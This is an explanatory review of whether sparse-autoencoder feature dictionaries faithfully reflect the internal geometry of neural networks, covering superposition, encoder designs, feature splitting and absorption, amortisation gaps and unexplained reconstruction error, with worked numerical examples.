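# Do Learned Feature Dictionaries Reflect the Internal Geometry of Neural Networks?

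## What a feature dictionary says about a network's activations

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and computes its output from them. A feature dictionary is a learned set of directions used to break those lists into parts that a person can name. It usually has more directions than a list has entries, and the sum of a few of them approximates any list that the network produces. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Most dictionaries today come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, and it has spread quickly. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability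 in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn a dictionary that approximates a network's activations very well and whose directions have sensible labels, even if the network arranges its information in some other way.

### Activations, features and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word) or one patch of an image. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, researchers mostly take activations from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. Each layer reads the current vector, computes one update with its attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and another with its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding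 AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out normalisation, as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention update. The activation at any layer is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything that the layers so far have written.

No single entry of that vector need mean anything. Rotate whatever the layers write to the residual stream, undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, and the network gives the same outputs with different numbers in every slot. So interpretability researchers look for meaning in directions instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations are sparse sums of directions, one direction per feature:

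h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + f_d(x)w_d.

Here f_i(x) is the strength of feature i in input x, which is zero for most features on most inputs, and w_i is a fixed direction. The strengths can be complicated functions of the input, but the activation has to be a linear function of the strengths. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is best represented this way, from a weak version, that some concepts are. The evidence they review favours the weak version. Their counterexamples to the strong version include features that extend over several interacting subspaces.

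A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more properties than its activations have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal, which is called superposition. They trained tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

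Superposition causes interference, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up any feature whose direction overlaps with it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, where two features, each present with probability p, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is present, a negative h means the second is, and the scheme fails only when both occur at once and cancel. A readout that sets negative values to zero explains 1 − p/(1−p) of each feature's variance, or about 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear readout explains at most half, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore depends on both sparsity and a nonlinear step to remove the interference.

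Toy models might make superposition in large language models seem more certain than it is. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. But Shi and colleagues point out that neurons would also do this if two perfectly orthogonal features were rotated 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, and Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

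### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, finding the directions is an old problem. Bruno Olshausen and David Field posed it for photographs in 1996. They looked for a dictionary from which a few elements at a time could rebuild patches of natural images, and the elements that emerged looked like wavelets, small localised ripples of light and dark, in surprising agreement with the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, state the task, known as sparse coding, as a joint search for a dictionary D and a code z for every data point x that make the total of

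‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

as small as possible, where R is a penalty on codes with many or large entries. Classical methods solve for z afresh at every data point, which is far too slow for the billions of activations that a language model generates. An SAE instead learns a fast rule that guesses the code in one step.

The rule is the encoder, and the dictionary is the decoder:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

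The encoder gives every dictionary element a score and passes the scores through a nonlinear function σ that turns most of them into zero. What remains is the code z. Each column of W_dec is one atom, a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up the atoms in the proportions that z gives, plus a constant offset. In the original design σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

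‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients (the L1 penalty). The atoms must have length one. Otherwise, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, explain, training could escape the penalty by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients to match.

Three numbers describe the result. The expansion factor is the ratio of atoms to dimensions. For example, Pythia-70M, one of the small models Cunningham and colleagues studied, has 512-dimensional activations, so an expansion factor of 2 gives 1,024 atoms. L0 is the average number of atoms active per activation. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs that fix L0 in advance commonly set it between 32 and 150. Explained variance is one minus the reconstruction's squared error divided by the variance of the activations. It is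 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always outputting the average activation.

Cunningham and colleagues and a team at Anthropic brought the method to language models in the same year. SAEs quickly grew larger. In June 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues) reported an SAE with 16 million atoms, trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

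### One activation, two exact descriptions

Suppose a network has two-dimensional activations, and one of them is x = (3, 4). One dictionary contains the unit-length atom (0.6, 0.8), and x is 5 times that atom. Another contains the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and x is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. Both dictionaries reconstruct x exactly, so we can't choose between them by reconstruction error.

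Training favors the single atom because it is sparser, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 penalty of 5λ, against an L0 of 2 and a penalty of 7λ for the pair. Whether this is the right choice depends on the network. The network may have one feature along (0.6, 0.8), which the two axes split. But the first coordinate may instead track "red" and the second "triangle", two properties that the network handles separately, in which case the single atom artificially blends them.

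More data helps only up to a point. Suppose the network also produces (3, 0) for red things that are not triangles and (0, 4) for triangles that are not red. With non-negative coefficients and only two atoms, the sparsest dictionary that reconstructs all three activations exactly is the correct one, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding a third atom, (0.6, 0.8), brings L0 down to 1 for every activation and cuts the total penalty from 14λ to 12λ, so sparsity again favors the blend. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the same effect in real SAEs, with "red triangle" as their example, and argue that it gets worse as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary that may use only one atom at a time can reconstruct everything perfectly by having an atom for every possible activation, but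 has no structure.

The L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients. With λ = 1 and the single atom, the loss for a coefficient c is (5 − c)² + c, which is smallest at c = 4.5 rather than at the true value of 5. Reconstructions are therefore systematically too short, and much of the later work on SAE design began as an attempt to fix this.

The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE zeroes negative scores and relies on the L1 penalty for further sparsity. TopK keeps the k highest scores for each activation and needs no penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which sets one limit on active atoms for the whole batch, so some activations use a single atom and others more than 80. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposed JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each atom, leaves scores above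 it unchanged and penalises L0 directly. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together and requires each to reconstruct the activation using only its own atoms, which keeps the early atoms general. The choice of variant also affects an atom's receptive field, the region of activation space where it can be active.

Principal component analysis (PCA) and transcoders are easy to confuse with SAEs. PCA finds orthogonal directions in order of how much variance they explain. It can't return more directions than there are dimensions, so on the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues it would find two axes instead of the five features. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its atoms therefore describe a computation rather than activations at one place, as an SAE's atoms do.

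### What there is to be faithful to

The internal geometry of a network is the arrangement of its activations, and it has three levels. The first consists of distances and angles. For a set of inputs, we can calculate all of these from the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between every pair of activations, since the squared distance between a and b is a·a + b·b − 2a·b. The same kind of table for feature directions shows how much they overlap. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.31 and non-neighbouring directions have one of −0.81.

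The second level is subspaces. The activations for one concept may vary along a line, in a plane or in a higher-dimensional subspace, and Hindupur and colleagues stress that the number of dimensions differs between concepts within one model. Truth looks roughly one-dimensional, while the days of the week occupy a plane. The third level is curves and surfaces, which activations can form within a subspace without filling it. The days of the week, for example, appear to form a ring in their plane.

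"Faithful" has at least four meanings when applied to a dictionary, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the word for reconstruction, meaning that an SAE is faithful if its approximation error is small. Many researchers also run the network on x̂ in place of x and measure how much its predictions worsen. This is a good test of whether the reconstruction error matters, but it can't distinguish the two dictionaries for (3, 4), because both produce exactly the same x̂.

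Faithfulness can also mean that a dictionary preserves similarities between inputs. The activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. If the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the codes are (3, 4) and (4, 3), and their similarity is still 0.96. If the atoms are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the codes are (5, 0) and (0, 5), and their similarity is zero. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the reconstructions keep the original similarity in either case. Anyone claiming that a dictionary preserves similarity therefore has to specify whether they mean the codes or the reconstructions.

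A stricter claim is that the dictionary recovers the network's own features, meaning that its atoms match them up to order and scale. Researchers can check this directly in synthetic data, where they chose the features, but not in a trained language model, where no one has a list of the true features. Shi and colleagues also distinguish recovering a feature's direction from reading off its value, since the value can be readable even when several different dictionaries fit the data equally well.

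The last sense is use, meaning that the network's later computation depends on the features the dictionary names. Lamsiyah and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for this. The natural test is to change a feature's coefficient and watch the output, but the result can mislead. They describe a case, from 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues, in which the edited direction combined two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit carried a signal from the first part to the second, which changed the answer by a route the network had not been using. An edit that leaves the output unchanged is also inconclusive, because the network may use the feature but have a second route to the same answer.

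## How the encoder and the training objective limit what can be found

A network may have a feature for which an SAE learns no separate atom. Sometimes no setting of the encoder's weights would turn an atom on for activations that contain the feature and off for all others. In other cases such a setting exists, but a different dictionary has a lower training loss.

### Where an atom can be active

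Hindupur and colleagues describe the encoder's nonlinear step as a projection. It replaces the scores, v = W_enc x + b_enc, with the nearest point in a constraint set S:

z = the point π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖².

SAE designs differ in S, the set onto which the encoder projects its scores. For ReLU, S contains every vector without negative entries, so scores of (2, −1, 0.5) become (2, 0, 0.5). For TopK, the vectors in S also have at most k non-zero entries, so with k = 1 the same scores become (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines ReLU with a second projection, onto vectors of zeros and ones, which switches each atom on or off. An SAE therefore solves a restricted version of sparse coding, in which only the codes its encoder can return are available.

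The encoder also determines the shape of each atom's receptive field. A ReLU atom is active wherever w·x + b > 0, which is a half-space on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. An atom can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept's activations from all the others. Suppose three concepts lie along a line, at 1, 2 and 3. Any half-line that contains 2 also contains 1 or 3, so no ReLU atom can be active for the middle concept alone. The code may still contain this information, because comparing two atoms can identify the middle concept, but someone who reads the atoms one at a time won't find it.

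A TopK atom is active when its score is among the k highest, so its region depends on every other atom. If the biases are zero, doubling an activation doubles all its scores and leaves their order unchanged. Each region is therefore a union of pyramids with their tips at the origin, and TopK can separate concepts by angle but not by length. TopK also allows every activation the same number of atoms, which suits data where all concepts have the same number of dimensions. As evidence that real networks break these conditions, Hindupur and colleagues cite "onion" features, which depend on an activation's length, and the fact that one model can contain both one-dimensional and two-dimensional concepts.

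They then designed an encoder for such data, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder). Each atom has a prototype, a point W_i in activation space, and its score is −λ‖x − W_i‖², so nearby prototypes score highest. SpaDE then applies sparsemax, which projects the scores onto the vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. Sparsemax does this by subtracting a common threshold from all scores and setting negative results to zero. For example, take prototypes at 0, 2 and 5 on a line, with λ = 1/4. An activation at 0.5 gets the code (0.75, 0.25, 0), while an activation at 0 gets (1, 0, 0). The number of active atoms thus varies with the input, and the region where an atom is active can be small and surrounded by other activations. Training also penalises the distance between an activation and the prototypes it uses, which pulls the prototypes towards the data.

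### How much the choice of encoder matters

Hindupur and colleagues first trained all four designs on clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. They scored atoms by F1, which is 1 when an atom is active for every point in a cluster and for nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms reached 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never got above 0.5 for a cluster closer to the origin that no line could separate. TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, while SpaDE reached 1 on both.

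The next dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied within subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded that cluster's dimension. The six-dimensional cluster required k = 8, and at that setting TopK explained the higher-dimensional clusters poorly. The other designs used more atoms for higher-dimensional clusters and passed 80% on nearly all of them.

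The pattern was similar but less stark in trained networks. Hindupur and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar and looked for atoms that matched parts of speech. Some SpaDE atoms had a perfect F1, while the ReLU and JumpReLU scores were lower and peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. They also trained SAEs with 200 atoms on the activations of DINOv2, an image model, for pictures from ten classes. SpaDE again had the atoms that best matched the classes, with perfect scores for a few, including French horn and gas pump.

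These experiments are good evidence that the encoder affects which concepts get their own atoms, but weaker evidence for SpaDE. SpaDE works much like a clustering method, so the tests suited it. The concepts in every dataset were mutually exclusive, but a token of ordinary text has many properties at once. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only exclusive concepts, and add that SpaDE can produce overly specialised atoms. They present SpaDE as an example of fitting the design to the data, and doubt that any one design is best everywhere.

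### Why dictionaries split and absorb features

Even with a perfect encoder, the training objective would still limit what an SAE can find. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) replaces the encoder's output with codes that can be any non-negative numbers, then analyzes which dictionary minimizes squared error plus an L1 penalty. The analysis explains two SAE behaviors that had puzzled researchers.

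In feature splitting, a concept that has one atom in a small dictionary has several narrower atoms in a larger one. For example, an atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate atoms for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes dictionaries with atoms for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. In feature absorption, the broad atom remains but fails to activate on some examples of the concept. An atom for words starting with S, for instance, may not activate on "short" because "short" has its own atom.

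Suppose a network represents "dog" along (1, 0) and "labrador" along (0, 1). Since every labrador is a dog, labradors produce the activation (1, 1), other dogs produce (1, 0), and everything else produces (0, 0). A dictionary with these two directions as its atoms reconstructs every activation exactly, and a labrador needs both atoms with coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the labrador atom is changed to (0.71, 0.71), a labrador needs only that atom, with a coefficient of 1.41, so its penalty falls to 1.41λ. The dictionary still has two atoms and reconstructs every activation exactly, but the "dog" atom is now active for every dog except labradors.

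The "red triangle" blend needed a third atom because red things and triangles also occurred separately. The labrador blend needs no extra atom, because a labrador that isn't a dog never occurs. If the labrador atom tilts gradually toward "dog", along (δ, 1), a labrador's coefficients are √(1+δ²) for that atom and 1 − δ for "dog". Their sum falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, and reconstruction is exact throughout, so there is no barrier on the way to the blend. Chanin and colleagues prove more generally that the sparsity loss decreases as the degree of absorption increases, provided the narrower feature sometimes occurs.

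A second network could instead have two mutually exclusive features, "labrador" along (0.71, 0.71) and "dog of another breed" along (1, 0). It would produce the same activations, so an SAE trained on them would learn the same dictionary. We therefore can't use absorption to tell which of the two networks we have.

Dorrell derives a condition that rules out the original dictionary. Take two atoms, d and e, at an angle θ to each other, and suppose that some inputs use neither. In an optimal dictionary,

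1 − cos θ ≤ (largest coefficient of e while d is off) / (average coefficient of e).

If e is active only together with d, the right-hand side is zero, and the condition holds only if the two atoms point the same way. So in an optimal dictionary, no atom is active only alongside another atom that points in a different direction. "Labrador" and "dog" atoms at right angles violate the condition, since 1 − cos 90° is 1. The absorbed pair satisfies it, because the labrador atom is active exactly when the other is off.

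Hierarchies easily violate the condition, but correlated features can satisfy it. Two features that usually occur together can each keep an atom if each sometimes reaches high values without the other. Mutually exclusive categories at right angles also satisfy the condition, provided that some inputs belong to none of them. Splitting is therefore stable, because when every breed has its own atom, no two of those atoms are active on the same input. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "everything else". A parent feature lost this way may still be recoverable from its children taken together. Curved concepts can also produce splitting, for a different reason.

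A feature that gets no atom can distort the atoms that remain. Suppose the SAE above had room for only one atom, half of all dogs were labradors, the offset were fixed at zero and the penalty were very small. The best atom would be about (0.85, 0.53), 32 degrees from the network's "dog" direction. More generally, Dorrell's conditions on the reconstruction error imply that an optimal dictionary can leave out a feature that varies widely while each atom is off. But if a missing feature occurs only when an atom is active, that atom must tilt towards it, even if the two features are at right angles in the network.

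### What happens as dictionaries grow

With unlimited atoms, splitting can continue until each activation has its own atom, and Dorrell shows that this is an optimal solution. If an activation uses several atoms, a single atom pointing straight at it would have a smaller coefficient than theirs combined. For example, one atom with a coefficient of 5 can replace two perpendicular atoms with coefficients of 3 and 4. Activations on the same ray from the decoder's offset can share an atom and differ in its coefficient, and activations very close to the offset need no atom. In one simulation, Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 atoms on points forming a cross in a plane, and only four became active, one for each arm.

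Current SAEs are far from this limit. Gao and colleagues trained 16 million atoms on 40 billion tokens, or one atom for every 2,500 tokens. But the limit shows that we can't expect a dictionary to converge on the network's features just because it is larger.

Dorrell also tested the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 atoms, trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. On web text like that used in training, none of the 14 million ordered pairs among the 3,700 most active atoms violated the condition. There were still no violations when the activity threshold was lowered to include 77 million pairs.

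Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations it was not trained on. There were 22 violations on activations from two layers earlier and 146 on those from four layers earlier. English Wikipedia produced none, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. In the French case, one atom had responded to foreign words in English text, and another to words such as "as" and "like". On French text, the foreign-word atom was active so widely that the other never fired without it, which created a hierarchy that was absent from the training data.

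The number of pairs that break the condition is a rough warning sign and doesn't measure how badly the SAE fits. When the SAE was applied two layers after the one it was trained on, its reconstructions were worse than using the average activation, yet only three pairs broke the condition. A pair can pass easily, since a single token with the child active and the parent off can be enough. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum of the objective, so training may not have reached one even if every pair passes. Passing also doesn't show that the atoms are the network's features, because a dictionary with absorption passes too.

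### One pass or many

Full sparse inference, which usually corrects a first guess many times, can find better codes than an SAE's single pass. This difference in quality is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

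O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a standard encoder can't close the gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together. For example, suppose three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and at most two are active at once. Every activation then has exactly one correct non-negative code. For the first feature's score to be correct, it must stay the same when the second or third feature is also active, so the encoder's direction for the first must be perpendicular to both of theirs. The only such vector in the plane is zero, which would give every activation the same score. If the encoder uses the feature directions themselves, a feature of strength 1 correctly scores 1 when active alone, but two features of strength 1 score only 0.5 each when active together.

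*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* warns that exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary doesn't guarantee the correct code, and the same three features show why. Their directions add up to zero, so the codes (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) give the same activation.

The theorem concerns perfect recovery of every possible sparse code. An encoder can still be nearly right on most inputs, and the limit need not apply to encoders with more layers. In synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that full sparse coding matched the true coefficients over 10% better than an SAE did. The result was less clear on GPT-2, where they asked a language model to explain 500 atoms from each method and then predict where the atoms would be active. The median F1 was 0.83 for an encoder with one hidden layer, but only about 0.6 for both the SAE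 and the iterative method. They suspect they tuned the iterative method poorly.

Better inference may also fail to make up for a badly learned dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with FISTA, a standard iterative algorithm. On synthetic data, tested with combinations of features that had not occurred together in training, the swap hardly helped, because many atoms pointed in the wrong directions. With the true dictionary, a classifier using FISTA codes reached about 97% accuracy at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the bottleneck was the learned dictionary. Learning the dictionary with FISTA from the start worked well up to about 500 features, but by 10,000 the correlation with the true features had fallen to about 0.3.

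The practical difference in language models was small. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues got an average accuracy of 95.8% from FISTA-trained codes, 94.6% from a TopK SAE and 95.6% from the raw activations. They expect one-pass encoders to do worst on new combinations of concepts, which none of these tasks test.

*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* also attributes absorption and splitting to the one-pass encoder, and reports that both became milder as the method relied less on that encoder. The encoder may well make them worse, but it can't be the only cause, because the absorbed dictionary for dogs and labradors has the lower loss even with perfect inference. A one-pass encoder can also produce that dictionary's codes exactly, since the direction (1, −1) gives other dogs a score of 1 and labradors a score of 0.

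### The cost of one concept per atom

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) work out how requiring each atom to stand for one concept would affect rate, measured by L0, and distortion, measured by squared reconstruction error. They measure polysemanticity, the mixing of concepts within an atom, as one minus the atom's highest squared cosine similarity with any true concept, averaged over atoms. In the absorbed dictionary, the "dog" atom scores 0 and the tilted labrador atom scores 0.5, so the average is 0.25.

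Lowering the permitted polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion. This much follows from the definitions, since a stricter requirement only removes options. To find the size of the cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that the true concepts are orthogonal, that each is either present or absent, and that every atom is a sum of whole concepts. An SAE with one concept per atom then obeys

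distortion + rate = average number of concepts present.

Each active atom that represents a single concept removes exactly one unit of error. If inputs contain three concepts on average, an SAE with such atoms and an L0 of 1 is left with an error of 2. An atom that combines concepts can remove more error at the same L0.

Which concepts an SAE combines depends on how often they occur together. Suppose an SAE has two atoms for three concepts: "dog", "leash" and an unrelated concept that takes up one atom. Out of 100 inputs with a dog, 60 also have a leash. An atom for "dog" alone would miss the leash 60 times, while an atom for "dog plus leash" would wrongly add one 40 times. Leashes without dogs add the same error either way, so the combined atom has lower total error, as it does whenever more than half of all dogs appear with a leash. A third atom would remove this reason for combining the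 concepts, but a wider dictionary also has room for extra atoms that represent combinations. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that lowering polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion requires different training data.

They also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions and found the predicted trade-off. Their use of the theory to judge existing measures of interpretability is less convincing. They reason that if one SAE has both a lower L0 and a lower error than another, it should be more polysemantic, and they check whether popular measures rank the two that way. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, a measure based on language-model explanations gave the opposite order for 89% of such pairs. But the theorem is about the least polysemantic SAE possible at each rate and distortion. A trained SAE can be more polysemantic than that minimum, so even a perfect measure could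 give the opposite order for some pairs.

### Which oddities are evidence about the network

An odd result is evidence about the network only if a differently organised network would have been less likely to produce it. Absorption doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the lack of a parent atom in a large dictionary. Both do indicate that one property rarely or never occurs without the other in the data. The lack of an atom for a concept is also weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it, especially if only one type of encoder has been tried. An atom that matches a concept closely is more informative, because the encoder could not have computed it unless the information was present in the activations. However, the match doesn't establish whether the network stores the concept along the atom's direction.

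Some oddities in a dictionary come partly from the SAE and partly from the network. Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs on Gemma 2 learn some atoms that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, many of them in pairs that point in opposite directions. The pairs disappear when the SAE allows negative coefficients. Dorrell explains this by solving the case of a single varying number exactly. When the penalty is small, an optimal dictionary uses one atom for the number if the number is at its lowest value at least half the time, and two opposite atoms otherwise. The split into two atoms therefore comes from the ban on negative coefficients. But the activations vary along the line the two atoms share on most tokens because of the network and the text, however the SAE divides that line.

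In the dog and labrador example, no dictionary method could distinguish the two candidate networks from natural activations alone, because both networks produce the same activations. An experimenter would have to construct an activation that never occurs naturally, such as (0, 1), feed it to the later layers, and see whether they respond as they do to the labrador part of (1, 1).

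## What is left over after reconstruction

An SAE's reconstruction x̂ almost never equals the activation x. The difference, x − x̂, contains everything the dictionary leaves out, and researchers often call it the "dark matter" of SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that the SAEs Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2024 explained at least 65% of the activations' variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. A dictionary could still describe the internal geometry well if this leftover were pure noise, but any structure in it would be geometry that the dictionary missed.

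### What the usual measures can hide

Explained variance counts all squared error equally, whether or not the error affects the network's output. Suppose activations vary along only two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second. A dictionary that reproduces only the first explains 99% of the variance, even if the network's output depends entirely on the second. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson et al., 2024) argues that SAEs tend to neglect features with small activations but strong effects, because SAEs are trained without regard to how later layers use the activations.

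Shi and colleagues describe two experiments in which variance was a poor guide to effect on the network's output. In 2024, Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE had used 593 atoms for the direction of highest variance, although changing the activations along it had no functional effect after the first token. An end-to-end SAE, which is trained to preserve the network's outputs, used two. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into two parts, one of which held 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that small part for another concept's put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

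Explained variance also depends on how much the activations vary. If the squared error stays at 1 while the variance rises from 4 to 100, explained variance rises from 75% to 99%. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports this kind of inflation across models of different sizes, where reconstructions preserved behavior less well as explained variance rose. The dictionary can also keep changing after the error stabilizes. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20 in a small transformer, while the atoms became more reproducible for over 1,000 epochs.

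Running the network on x̂ in place of x is a more direct test. The usual score is loss recovered,

1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_ablated − L_original),

where L is the average cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. L_ablated is the loss after replacing the activation with something uninformative, often a vector of zeros. Suppose the original loss is 2, the SAE raises it to 2.4, and zeros raise it to 12. The SAE then recovers 96% of the loss. If the experimenter uses the average activation instead of zeros, and this raises the loss only to 6, the same SAE recovers 90%. Researchers have used both, so their scores are not directly comparable.

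A reconstruction can also score high and still seriously damage the model's predictions, because the score's baseline is removing the activation, which is far more destructive. When Gao and colleagues inserted reconstructions from their 16-million-atom SAE into GPT-4, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute (cited in O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025, *Resurrecting the Salmon*).

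Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the network gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first is correct. If the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the loss stays the same. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions, P before the replacement and Q after it:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln[P(t)/Q(t)],

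where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. Here it is 0.42, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. But a low KL doesn't mean that x̂ is close to x. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, point out that end-to-end SAEs usually combine a low KL with a large squared error, and that they may get the right output by a different path through the network.

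### Linear and nonlinear error

None of these scores describes the error itself. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of it they could predict from the original activation with a linear regression. They looked for the matrix B that makes the average of

‖Bx − (x − x̂)‖²

as small as possible. The linear error is then Bx, and the nonlinear error is what remains, (x − x̂) − Bx. (The regression also includes a constant offset.)

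A feature missing from the dictionary produces error that is a linear function of the activation. For example, if activations have two coordinates and the SAE has an atom only for the first, the error on (a, b) is (0, b). Thresholds make the error nonlinear. Suppose an atom reconstructs a perfectly when a is at least 1 and outputs zero otherwise. For a = 0, 0.5 and 2, the errors are 0, 0.5 and 0, and no straight line passes through all three points.

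Engels and colleagues applied this test to publicly released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and scored them on another 97,000. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. This share was lower for SAEs with more atoms or a higher L0. A separate regression predicted only the error's squared length, ‖x − x̂‖², and explained between 70% and 95% of its variance. Its predictions were worst in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the length of the activation, generally did much worse.

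Features the dictionary has not learned could explain why the error's length is so predictable. Suppose the error consists of two perpendicular features, u with strength 2 and v with strength 3, each either present or absent. Its squared length is 4 with u alone, 9 with v alone and 13 with both. The inner product of the activation with 2u + 3v equals the squared length in each case, provided that the activation's other features are perpendicular to u and v.

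Shrinkage may also explain part of the linear error, but not all of it. An SAE that always returned 0.9x would leave an error of 0.1x, and Engels and colleagues found that the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short. But error from shrinkage alone would point in the same direction as x, and the predicted error's cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5.

The figures of 15% to 72% are averages over coordinates, and Shi and colleagues warn that such an average need not equal the predictable share of the total error. For example, if one coordinate of the error has a variance of 99 and is unpredictable, and another has a variance of 1 and is perfectly predictable, the average is 50% but only 1% of the total error is predictable. The figures are therefore good evidence that the error has linear structure, but weaker evidence of how much it has.

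As dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank but the nonlinear error hardly changed. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear error was a roughly constant share of the activations' variance at a fixed L0. In the other layers they checked, this share fell somewhat with dictionary size, though they had few SAEs to compare. The tokens that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were also mostly the same as for smaller ones.

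To see whether the linear and nonlinear errors differ in kind, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. They started from a 16,000-atom SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear error. A language model's descriptions of the atoms were also about five percentage points more accurate for the linear error. These results fit the idea that the linear error contains more unlearned features, but the differences are small, and neither error was easy to decompose.

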